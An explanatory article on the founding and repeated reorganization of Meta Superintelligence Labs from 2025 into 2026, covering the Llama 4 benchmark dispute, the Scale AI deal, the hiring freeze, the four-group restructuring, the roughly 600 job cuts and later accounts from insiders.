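# The creation and repeated reorganization of Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025

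## Meta's AI teams before June 2025 and the memo that founded the new division

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has kept all its AI teams in a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) since 30 June 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, set up the division to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. He chose Alexandr Wang, who had been head of the data company Scale AI, and the investor Nat Friedman to lead it. Within four months Meta had split the division into four groups, stopped most hiring for it and cut about 600 of its jobs. Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from leaked memos, accounts by people involved, and figures on staff, money and released models.

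### Meta's AI teams in spring 2025

Meta's oldest AI team is Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), a long-term research lab that Yann LeCun founded in 2013 with Rob Fergus, a fellow professor at New York University. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist by 2025, doubted that large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, would reach human-level intelligence, and he wanted FAIR to look for other routes. FAIR's director, Joelle Pineau, left that spring, and Fergus returned from Google in May to take over, according to *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025). LeCun rejected the idea that FAIR was "dying a slow death" and called the departures a "new beginning", according to *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025).

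Meta also had a generative AI group, which was separate from FAIR and much more commercial. It built the Llama family of language models and the Meta AI assistant that runs on them. Meta let outsiders download and modify the Llama models. The company calls this open source, though many people argue that Llama's terms don't meet the strict definition.

On 27 May 2025 Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, split the generative AI group in two. Connor Hayes led AI Products, which covered the Meta AI assistant, AI Studio, and the AI features inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel led AGI Foundations, which covered the Llama models and work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at about human level across a wide range of tasks.) FAIR stayed separate, except for one multimedia team that moved to AGI Foundations.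 Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, based on Cox's memo, adds that nobody lost a job. Cox wanted to give each team "more ownership" and make the teams less dependent on one another. Meta had reshuffled its AI teams in 2023, also in the hope of moving faster.

So Cox was trying to solve a problem of speed. Zuckerberg seems to have concluded that same spring that the problem was instead a lack of the right people. Five weeks after Cox's memo, he put both new teams and FAIR under someone from outside the company.

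### Llama 4 and Zuckerberg's dissatisfaction

Meta released the first Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, for download on 5 April 2025. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta also previewed a third model, Behemoth, which was still in training and which it called one of the smartest language models in the world. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), against 400 billion for Maverick, and Meta used its outputs to help train Maverick.

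Independent test results were mixed. On an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from seven evaluations, Maverick initially scored 49 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, which scored 53. Maverick also used about half as many active parameters as V3, which makes it cheaper to run. Maverick and Scout did poorly on long texts, although Meta had advertised Scout as able to take in 10 million tokens (word fragments). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes a test by Fiction.live in which a model must follow a layered story and work out who knows what. At 120,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6 percent right, Maverick 28.1 percent and Scout 15.6 percent.

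A dispute over one score hurt Meta's reputation more. LMArena runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which rates models by having visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Meta's announcement gave Maverick a rating of 1417 and noted that the figure belonged to "an experimental chat version", which wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons than the model people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it tightened its policy. The downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

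Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the rules did not expressly forbid customized versions. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants. Al-Dahle also denied the more serious charge that Meta had trained the models on the test questions, and blamed uneven results on outside services that were still setting the models up. LeCun later gave a less flattering account. Maverick's 32nd place is good evidence that the advertised rating was a poor guide to the model people downloaded, but fairly weak evidence that the model was poor, since the gaps between neighbors on the leaderboard were often marginal and some widely used Anthropic models also ranked low.

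*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that LMArena allowed a few favored companies to publish only their best result. Publishing only the best result inflates scores even if no variant is tuned for the leaderboard. If 27 equally good variants had measured ratings that differed only by normally distributed noise, the highest rating would be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true value. Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also tested privately, but Meta tested the most variants. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

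In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth's release first to June and then to "fall or later", though Meta had never publicly committed to a date (Nusca, 2025, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). Engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and some staff doubted that the gain over earlier versions justified releasing it, according to RTÉ's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*. Meta never released it, which Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, attributes to poor performance. Meta also did not yet have a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all had one.

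The people who had started Llama were also leaving. Of the 14 researchers credited on the 2023 paper that introduced it, 11 had left by May 2025, according to a Business Insider count cited in *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* (Johnivan, 2025). Some joined Mistral, Anthropic, Cohere and Thinking Machines Lab. The count covers more than two years of departures, so it doesn't show how many people left because of Llama 4, but it does suggest that Meta had trouble keeping researchers before that release.

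Bloomberg reported in June, according to The Decoder's summary, that Llama 4's reception and Behemoth's delays had pushed Zuckerberg to recruit a "Superintelligence Group" of about 50 people. He was reportedly conducting the interviews himself and seating the team near his office. That explanation of his motives is second-hand. In his own memo at the end of the month, Zuckerberg did not mention how Llama 4 had gone.

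### The Scale AI deal

Zuckerberg's most expensive recruit was Wang, who had co-founded Scale AI in 2016 at 19. Scale hires large numbers of people to label and write training data for AI companies, and its customers included OpenAI, Google and Meta. On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it would invest in Scale and that Wang would join Meta with a small group of colleagues. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, valuing the company at more than $29 billion. The stake carries no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Wang kept a seat on Scale's board.

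Microsoft, Amazon and Google had already used deals of this kind to bring in the leaders of AI startups without buying the companies outright. Goldman notes that antitrust regulators find such deals harder to block than acquisitions. Meta's $14.3 billion bought it almost half of Scale, a working business, and a closer commercial relationship with the company. But the stake is non-voting, which gives Meta little say in how Scale operates, and Wang's move was a central part of the deal.

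### The memo of 30 June 2025

Zuckerberg announced the new division in a memo to staff on Monday 30 June, which Fortune obtained and printed in full. There is little reason to doubt the text, because a month later Zuckerberg repeated its main points to investors, some of them almost word for word, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025).

MSL would include "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams", plus a new lab for the next generation of models. This was a change for FAIR, which Cox had left outside his structure in May. Wang, whom Zuckerberg called "the most impressive founder of his generation", became Chief AI Officer and head of MSL. Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing platform, had sat on an advisory group at Meta for a year. He would "partner with Alex to lead MSL" and run AI products and applied research. That wording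 could have meant that Friedman was Wang's equal or his deputy, but Zuckerberg clarified on the July call that Wang was "leading the overall team".

Choosing Wang was risky. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that Wang is not a computer scientist and that Meta's many AI researchers might not take well to such a leader. Friedman was a longtime investor in Scale, so the two people at the top of MSL already had business ties.

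Zuckerberg then introduced 11 new hires by name. Sorted by their last employer, they came from four companies:

| Last employer | New hires | Work that Zuckerberg credited to them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (7) | Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu, Shengjia Zhao | ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4o with its voice and image features, the "o-series" reasoning models |
| Google DeepMind (2) | Jack Rae, Pei Sun | Training and reasoning for the Gemini models |
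| Anthropic (1) | Joel Pobar | Inference, the running of trained models |
| Sesame (1) | Johan Schalkwyk | Technical lead for Maya, a voice assistant |

By Zuckerberg's description, eight of the 11 had worked on reasoning models, the kind of model Meta had failed to release. Pobar was returning to Meta, after working there for 11 years earlier in his career. Zuckerberg was showing off his recruits and credited several of them with the same OpenAI models, so his descriptions are a poor guide to what any one person did.

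Zuckerberg announced two tracks of model development. Work on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 would continue, because Llama powered the Meta AI assistant, which by Meta's count had more than a billion monthly users. At the same time, a small group would start research on the next generation of models, aiming "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". He was still assembling this group, later named TBD Lab, and described it as "talent-dense". The idea is that a few excellent researchers achieve more than a large team of mixed ability. In July he told investors that hundreds or thousands of engineers can usefully work on Instagram or the advertising system at once, because each can test a change without understanding the whole. But for leading research on superintelligence, he said, you want "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head".

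The target was vague. The frontier presumably means the most capable models anyone has, but Zuckerberg named no test or rival to measure against, and "or so" left the deadline loose. By setting the target, he acknowledged that Meta was not at the frontier in June 2025. The wording was bolder on the July call, when Meta said its new models would "push the frontier" in the same period. MSL released its first models under the new name Muse in 2026.

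Zuckerberg closed with four reasons why Meta was "uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence to the world":

- Its business could pay for far more computing power than smaller labs could afford.
- It had more experience of building products that reach billions of people.
- It led the fast-growing market for AI glasses and other wearables.
- Its company structure let it move with "vastly greater conviction and boldness", presumably a reference to Zuckerberg's own control of the shareholder vote.

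These are reasons to think that Meta could fund a strong model and distribute it once somebody had built one, not that Meta was good at AI research. That fits a plan that depended on hiring people to build the model. The first reason also distinguishes Meta more from a startup than from Google or Microsoft, which were spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers too.

Zuckerberg did not mention safety, risk or the open release of models in the memo. That omission alone may not mean much, because the memo was a staff announcement about who reports to whom, not a policy statement.

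Even so, he named people to run the division, its products and its applied research, and nobody to run safety.

### What Zuckerberg meant by superintelligence

The memo does not define superintelligence, and reporters interpreted the term differently. Fortune took it to mean AI that performs beyond human level at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta 'Superintelligence' Group, More Hires* (2025) used a less demanding definition, systems that complete tasks "as well as or even better than humans", which comes close to what other companies call AGI. Zuckerberg gave the most demanding definition on the July call, "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way".

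These differences matter when judging the division by its stated purpose, because a system could pass Bloomberg's test years before it passed Zuckerberg's. When an analyst on the call asked how to tell whether Meta was on track, Zuckerberg listed the quality of the people on the teams, the quality of the models, and how much those models improved Meta's other AI systems. These are sensible measures for a chief executive to watch, but a company could do well on all of them without getting close to superintelligence.

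Zuckerberg's own term "personal superintelligence" concerns who controls the technology and what for. He explained it in a public letter of 30 July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. Each person would have a superintelligence to help them reach their goals, make things or be a better friend. He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he said, want to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". He expected glasses that see and hear what their wearer does to become people's main computing devices. The vision may still be sincere, but it suits a company that sells such glasses and makes its money from people's social lives, which is a reason to read the contrast with rivals as partly marketing.

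### The July letter on risk and open release

The letter also briefly addressed safety, which the memo had not mentioned. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be rigorous about mitigating them and "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not specify the concerns or describe any safeguard. Elsewhere in the letter he reported "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and on the call he described self-improvement as a very important area of research. As an example, he said that teams had adapted Llama 4 to build agents that help improve Facebook's algorithm, though so far in low volume.

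The line about open source drew the most attention, because Zuckerberg had been the best-known defender of open release among the heads of large technology companies. In 2024 he had written that open source "is necessary for a positive AI future", since it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, suggested that the letter might be preparing readers for Meta to scale back open release. Nolan also noted that Zuckerberg had already qualified his support in 2024, when he said on a podcast that a significant change in AI capabilities might make open release unsafe.

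Zuckerberg denied any real change in Meta's policy on releasing models when a JPMorgan analyst asked about it on the day of the letter. He said Meta had always released some models and kept others back, and he expected it to go on doing both. But he then gave a reason for holding models back that he had left out of the letter. Some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could use them, he said, and he wondered whether sharing those would be "primarily helping competitors". He mentioned safety only after that. A year earlier, he had argued that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models. By July 2025, he had both a commercial and a safety reason for holding models back, so a decision to keep a particular model closed would not by itself show which reason had prompted it.

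## What Meta's memos ordered in August and October 2025

About two weeks after Zuckerberg's letter, Meta stopped most hiring for MSL. By late October, Wang had divided MSL into four groups and cut about 600 jobs from three of them. Journalists obtained the memos behind all three decisions, and Meta commented publicly on each.

### The hiring freeze

Meta began the hiring freeze in the week of 11 August, and the Wall Street Journal reported it on 20 August. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025), an article for The Verge, quotes the memo telling staff that Meta was "temporarily pausing hiring across all MSL teams", except for "business critical roles". Wang's staff would meet weekly to consider those exceptions case by case. Meta's stated reason was that leaders wanted time to budget for 2026 headcount after so much change and growth in 2025.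 The memo also described such pauses as common at Meta over the previous two years.

The Journal reported that Meta also barred the division's employees from moving between its teams and did not tell them how long the freeze would last, according to Dawn's *Meta freezes AI hiring, calls it ‘basic organisational planning’* (2025). Any exception for an outside hire needed Wang's approval, according to Quartz's *Meta said to be pausing its very expensive AI hiring spree*.

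Meta played down the news. A spokesperson told Reuters that "all that's happening here is some basic organisational planning". Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, wrote on X that the changes were "mundane" and consisted of a temporary pause on some hiring during planning and a structure for the new superintelligence work now that many people had joined. Wang denied that Meta was pulling back and wrote that the company was "truly only investing more and more" in MSL.

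The official account has some merit. Meta gave its own staff much the same explanation as it gave the press, and a company can easily pause hiring while it spends more on data centers. But Meta had just recruited more than 50 AI researchers and engineers in a few months. *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* (Glover, 2025) reproduces the Journal's breakdown, which includes more than 20 from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google, three each from Apple and xAI, and two from Anthropic. These hires were too few to strain the headcount plan of a division of thousands, but their pay may well have strained the budget. Some packages reportedly reached $300 million over four years, a figure Meta disputes.

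Budgeting also doesn't explain the ban on internal moves very well, since changing teams within MSL doesn't affect its total headcount. The ban makes more sense as preparation for a reorganization, when managers want people to stay put until they have settled the new structure. Cat Valverde, founder of Enterprise AI Solutions, told Glover that the freeze was "less about saving money, and more about pausing the game of musical chairs". Stone's post, which mentioned the new structure alongside the planning, is also compatible with this explanation.

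### The four groups in Wang's memo of 19 August

Wang announced the new structure in a memo on Tuesday 19 August. According to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, he wrote that Meta had to organize around "research, product and infra", the areas critical to reaching superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025) reported the same day that the aim was to "accelerate" the work. Business Insider published the memo's contents, and The Verge and Bloomberg also reported on it from copies they had seen. Meta did not respond when asked to confirm the contents for Goldman's *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (2025), but Stone's post acknowledged the new structure.

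Research went to two groups, TBD Lab and FAIR, which is why three areas produced four groups:

| Group | Task | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Train and scale up Meta's largest models, and explore new directions | Alexandr Wang |
| FAIR | Do long-term research and supply ideas for TBD Lab's models | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist |
| Products and Applied Research | Turn models and research into consumer products | Nat Friedman |
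| MSL Infra | Build computing clusters, data systems and developer tools | Aparna Ramani |

Fergus, LeCun, Friedman and Ramani would all report to Wang. This formally made Friedman Wang's subordinate, as Zuckerberg had indicated in July. Wang now ran both the whole division and TBD Lab, one of its four groups, so he would also settle any dispute between TBD Lab and the other three.

Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT and one of the recruits Zuckerberg had named in June, was chief scientist of MSL as a whole. It is less clear whom he reported to. Goldman describes him as head of the research team and counts him among the group leaders reporting to Wang, but Glover found no mention of his manager. LeCun remained chief scientist at FAIR, so the division had two chief scientists, with Zhao in the broader role.

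Accounts also differ slightly on the other leaders. Glover lists Amir Frenkel, former co-head of AGI Foundations, as running MSL Infra with Ramani. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*, which follows Bloomberg, reports that Ramani ran it, while Frenkel and his former co-head Ahmad Al-Dahle moved to "strategic MSL initiatives" under Wang. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* cites a New York Times report, based on two people who knew of the plans, that Friedman shared the product work with Daniel Gross, the former head of the startup Safe Superintelligence.

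TBD Lab had the task closest to MSL's stated purpose. Wang described it as a small team working on every stage of building a large model: pre-training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data; post-training, which shapes how it responds; and reasoning. He also mentioned an "omni model" without explaining the term. Glover guesses that it means a single model that handles text, images, sound and other kinds of data. The Information expected several new recruits to take leading roles in the lab: Jack Rae, Jiahui Yu, Hongyu Ren and Pei Sun, who were all on Zuckerberg's list in June, and Ruoming Pang, who came from Apple.

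FAIR's job changed more than its leadership. Wang now called the lab "an innovation engine for MSL" whose ideas and projects would go into "the larger model runs conducted by TBD Lab". A run is one training of a large model, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Because mistakes in large runs are expensive, researchers usually try an idea on small models first. Under Wang's plan, FAIR would do much of that earlier work. Glover calls this a major shift for a lab that had worked more like an academic institute, though Outlook Business reports that FAIR would keep its focus on long-term projects and basic science. A lab can do both, but the two aims compete for the same people and chips, and FAIR's leaders now reported to Wang, who also ran TBD Lab.

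Friedman's group took over the teams for the Meta AI assistant, voice, media, "embodiment" and outside developers, and a team called Trust. Trust teams at technology companies usually handle misuse and harmful content. If this one did, Wang placed that work in the group responsible for launching products.

He also dissolved AGI Foundations, 12 weeks after Chris Cox had created it. According to Glover, its members would move to the product, infrastructure and FAIR groups, and the memo did not mention any going to TBD Lab. TBD Lab became responsible for the Llama models, so Wang separated them from most of the team that had built them, though a few unmentioned members may have followed the work. Connor Hayes, who had led AI Products, the other half of Cox's structure, had already moved to Threads, Meta's social network.

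Wang conceded in the memo that "org changes can be disruptive", but argued that getting the structure right would let Meta reach superintelligence "with more velocity over the long term". Daniel Newman, who heads the research firm Futurum Group, told Goldman that the team would need time to adjust before it could develop more competitive models. Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester was unconcerned by the upheaval and thought frequent changes of direction were normal in such a fast-moving field.

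### Why the press called it the fourth restructuring

Many articles about the August memo describe it as Meta's fourth reorganization of its AI work in six months, a count that comes from one outlet. On Friday 15 August, four days before Wang's memo, The Information reported that Meta was planning its "fourth restructuring", citing three people familiar with the matter. Reuters' *Meta plans fourth restructuring of AI efforts in six months* repeated the figure with attribution, and other outlets repeated it too.

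Two of the three earlier changes were Cox's split of the generative AI group on 27 May and Zuckerberg's creation of MSL on 30 June. The third was probably a reshuffle in early February. Loredana Crisan, who ran Messenger, moved to the generative AI group, and two of that group's chief engineers, Ryan Cairns and Ning Li, went to other parts of Meta, according to a TipRanks summary of another article in The Information. Kalley Huang worked on both that article and the one with the count. The timing also fits, since the February changes took place just over six months before the August report.

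ETCentric counted differently, calling the August change the third "in as many months". That count works if it starts with the May split and excludes February, when Meta moved some leaders but, as far as the summary shows, did not change the team structure. Bloomberg wrote "again" and Goldman wrote "once more", but neither gave a number.

"Third" and "fourth" are both defensible counts, but the changes differed greatly in size. The June change affected every AI team at Meta, while the February one mostly concerned a handful of managers. Within three months from late May, Meta put the Llama staff in a new team, placed a new division above it, and then dissolved the team. That is a better reason to doubt the stability of Meta's plans than the total of four changes.

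### The memo of 22 October

In a memo on Wednesday 22 October, Wang announced that Meta would cut roughly 600 positions from FAIR, the product group and the infrastructure group, but none from TBD Lab, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations*. Staff in the United States would learn by 7 a.m. Pacific time that day whether they had lost their jobs. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) drew on the memo separately and quotes the same central sentence. ClickOrlando's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* reports that Meta confirmed the cuts the same day.

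After the cuts MSL had just under 3,000 employees, according to Buntz (2025), in *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers*. It would then have had just under 3,600 before them, and Meta cut about one job in six:

600 ÷ (3,000 + 600) ≈ 17 percent

Fox Business' *Meta cuts 600 jobs amid AI expansion push* also gives a workforce figure of nearly 3,000 but does not specify whether that was before or after the cuts. If it was before, Meta cut about one in five of those jobs. The lower estimate is safer because Buntz states plainly that the figure counts the workforce that remained.

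Wang justified the cuts by writing that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would be "more load-bearing" and have more scope and impact. Axios reported that Meta had concluded its older AI efforts were too bureaucratic.

The argument that a smaller group needs fewer conversations to reach a decision has simple arithmetic behind it. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of people. Going from 3,600 people to 3,000 removes 17 percent of the people but 31 percent of the pairs. Very few of those pairs need to talk, however. How long a decision takes depends far more on how many managers and teams must agree to it, and a division can lose a sixth of its staff and still require all the same approvals. The argument is stronger if Meta chose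 which jobs to cut in order to remove layers of management or teams with overlapping work.

Wang's reasoning also fits poorly with Zuckerberg's July argument for small groups, which was about superintelligence research, not products. Three months later, Wang argued for smaller teams while cutting the product and infrastructure groups. TBD Lab, the group to which Zuckerberg's argument applied most directly, was still growing and had recently hired Ananya Kumar, a research scientist at OpenAI, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab. The two positions aren't contradictory, since a product group can be too large even if it should be larger than a research lab. But talent density alone doesn't justify cutting the other groups.

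Laid-off employees had a termination date of 21 November, 30 days after the announcement. Until then they were in what Meta called a "non-working notice period". Meta did not expect them to work and immediately cut off their access to its internal systems. Severance was 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for every year of service, adjusted for the notice period, according to Outlook Business' *Meta to Cut 600 AI Jobs Months After Billion-Dollar Hiring Spree*.

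Meta encouraged these employees to apply for other jobs at the company. When it announced the cuts, it expected most of them to find one, but it did not guarantee anyone a new post. "This is a talented group of individuals," Wang wrote, "and we need their skills in other parts of the company." If most of them did find other jobs at Meta, some headlines overstated how many people became unemployed by reporting "600 layoffs".

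Meta also had to file a notice with California under the WARN Act, which requires large employers to give warning of mass layoffs. Buntz reports that the notice listed at least 318 layoffs at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, a little over half of the total. The notice is useful evidence because a company has less freedom to present a decision favorably in a legal filing than in a memo.

Meta also cut jobs in its risk organization during the same week, and some coverage conflated those cuts with the 600 at MSL. Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told risk staff that Meta was replacing manual reviews with more automated ones and needed fewer people in some areas. Meta did not disclose how many risk jobs it cut. According to Fox Business, these cuts were in a separate part of the company, so Meta's explanation about automation applied only to them.

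On Monday 27 October, five days after the memo, Meta moved Vishal Shah to MSL to lead AI product under Friedman. Shah had spent four years running Meta's metaverse work, its effort to build shared virtual worlds. Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025) takes the move as a sign that Meta was still working out how to structure its AI teams. Friedman's group lost staff and gained a senior manager from elsewhere in Meta within a week, which supports that reading, but one appointment is a much smaller change than the August reorganization.

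### Meta's motives and the effects of the changes

The memos are strong evidence of what Meta ordered and the reasons it gave staff, but much weaker evidence of why it acted. Executives who write to thousands of employees can expect the text to leak, so they have a strong incentive to choose an explanation that sounds constructive.

In the August freeze memo, Meta told staff it was planning "our 2026 headcount growth". A person familiar with the reorganization told Bloomberg that it involved no layoffs. But according to Capital Brief, the New York Times was already reporting that Meta was considering eliminating roles or moving staff because the AI division had become so large. Wang cut the 600 jobs in October, nine weeks after the memo. Meta may have had cuts in mind all along and used the freeze to prepare for them, or it may have decided on them only in the autumn, once the four groups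 had drawn up their budgets. Both explanations fit everything Meta wrote at the time, but the Times report makes the first somewhat more likely.

It is also hard to judge from the memos whether the changes worked. Cox split the generative AI group in May to make it faster, Wang created the four groups in August to "accelerate" progress, and in October he cut jobs so that decisions would take less time. The repeated aim suggests that Meta's leaders still thought the division was too slow after two reorganizations. But nine weeks was too short to find out whether the August structure could produce a better model.

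## What people inside Meta said about the changes

Zuckerberg and Wang talked about the changes at length in October 2026, as Meta released Muse Wonder, the first MSL model it calls frontier-class. Yann LeCun gave his version around the start of 2026, when he was leaving to found a company. Yuandong Tian, a researcher laid off in the October 2025 cuts, posted about them within days. Zuckerberg and LeCun both trace the overhaul to Llama 4 but disagree about what had gone wrong at Meta.

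### The call in April 2025 and Wang's memo

Zuckerberg began asking for advice in April 2025, soon after Llama 4 came out. Wang was in a staff meeting when Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask whether he had time for a call. Zuckerberg recalled that they spoke for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that the two men told this story on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe.

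Zuckerberg recalls Wang telling him first that Meta didn't need a lot of people, because "talent density is the thing that matters", and second that it should be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said he was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4" and was prepared to rebuild the team, so he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs. The podcast's page, Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), calls this decision a "complete talent reboot".

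If the call took place in April, Zuckerberg had Wang's memo by 2 May at the latest, more than three weeks before Chris Cox split the generative AI group. Wang has said that the Scale deal took five or six weeks from the first call, according to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of his interview with the podcaster David Senra. The deal was announced on 12 June, which would put the first call in early May, so one of the two men is probably slightly wrong, unless Wang was counting to the day they agreed terms. On either timing, Zuckerberg was probably already negotiating with Wang when Cox promised the Llama team "more ownership", so Cox's structure may have been out of date before he announced it.

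Wang had a lot to gain from this advice. After consulting him, Zuckerberg concluded that he lacked the right people and hired Wang to find them, and Meta bought almost half of Wang's company. The advice may still have been good, but the public knows the memo only through Zuckerberg's recollection 18 months later, with Wang sitting beside him.

### Wang's argument for talent density

Wang explained his case for small teams more fully to Senra than he had in his October 2025 memo to staff. He said the returns to research follow a power law, with a handful of results accounting for most of the total. He compared research to digging for diamonds rather than building a skyscraper. Each extra crew on a skyscraper adds a bit more building, but most holes in a diamond field are empty and a few hold nearly all the value, so it matters far more who chooses where to dig.

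But a power law alone doesn't favor small teams. If the chance that an idea is worth more than *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−1.5</sup>, the expected value of the best of *n* independent ideas grows in proportion to *n*<sup>2/3</sup>. Ten times as many attempts then make the best idea about 4.6 times as valuable, which is a reason to hire more researchers. Wang's conclusion follows only if better researchers have much better ideas, or if something other than staff limits the number of attempts.

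A lab can afford only a few training runs for its largest models, so much depends on the judgment of the people who decide what goes into each run. That supports keeping TBD Lab small. It is a weaker argument for cutting FAIR, because Wang had just asked FAIR to supply ideas for those runs, and researchers can test many ideas cheaply on small models.

Wang also argued that at large organizations every product manager tries to squeeze something into a product, and that users can tell when people with different aims have stitched it together. He wanted Muse, the personal assistant that MSL released in September 2026, to reflect a single view of what it should be. Fewer than 200 people worked on its model and the product combined. Meta's leaders thought Muse might be one of the company's most important products of the year, but they deliberately kept other departments from joining the work.

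With Muse, a small team finished a big project inside Meta. But the team relied on computing clusters and data systems that many other people had built, so Muse depended on the work of more than 200 people. Nobody ran a larger team on the same project for comparison.

Huxiu also writes that more than 200 researchers report directly to Wang. Spending 15 minutes a week with each of them would take 50 hours, so he can't be managing them in the usual sense. He says he has moved from the hands-on style he had at Scale to something more like coaching, where his job is to create conditions for excellent people to do their best work. The flat structure probably affects speed more than the team's size does, because it removes layers of approval.

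### Susan Li's warning

In the Cheeky Pint conversation, Zuckerberg said that late in 2025 Meta was about to commit "like $100 billion, $200 billion" before he and his colleagues had seen the new models. He asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. Witman notes that Zuckerberg gave the figure offhand, though Meta's planned spending for 2026 was roughly that large.

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, put the same concern to Wang more forcefully at a gathering of executives in Hawaii. Wang said she pulled him aside many times to tell him that "this model has to work" and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". At that point, six months after Meta founded MSL, its leaders could judge the recruits and the team's progress, but not yet the finished product.

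Wang and Zuckerberg told these stories once they had a model to show, which makes their doubts sound like courage. Wang gave no interviews about Meta until May 2026, a month after MSL released its first model, Muse Spark. Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) says he had "basically been in hiding". Zuckerberg was less upbeat as recently as July 2026, when he said that Meta's work on AI agents wasn't progressing as fast as he had hoped (Wheatley, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast*). That was in the middle of the seven months of polishing that Wang later described to Senra as long and fairly painful. The two accounts are compatible, but Zuckerberg's is probably closer to how the work felt at the time.

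### LeCun's explanation of Llama 4

LeCun told colleagues in November 2025 that he planned to leave Meta and found a startup, according to a Financial Times report cited in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025). He then explained his decision to the newspaper's Melissa Heikkilä over a three-and-a-half-hour lunch in Paris. The interview was in the news by early January 2026.

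In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, Heikkilä reports LeCun's account of how Llama declined. LeCun said Zuckerberg created the generative AI group after ChatGPT appeared, to turn research into products faster. Zuckerberg later put more pressure on the group, and communication between it and the researchers broke down. LeCun said his side had "a lot of new ideas and really cool stuff" to offer, but the group kept choosing what was "essentially safe and proved". "When you do this, you fall behind," he said.

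There is a good argument in this. A team that adopts only methods that have already worked elsewhere will usually be some months behind whoever invented them, however able its members. Pressure to ship makes this worse, because trying an untested idea might make the team miss its deadline. On this view, Zuckerberg caused part of the problem, and replacing the staff would not solve it if he put the same pressure on their replacements.

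LeCun also conceded that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", because the team used different models for different benchmarks. Briefly's *Yann LeCun* notes that many outside testers had failed to match Meta's published scores. Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier blamed outside services, which may explain some of the gaps, but not the one on Chatbot Arena, where Meta had entered a customized version. LeCun did not accuse the team of training on test questions, which Al-Dahle had denied. But LeCun's remark suggests that Meta used customized versions on other tests too, which it had not acknowledged.

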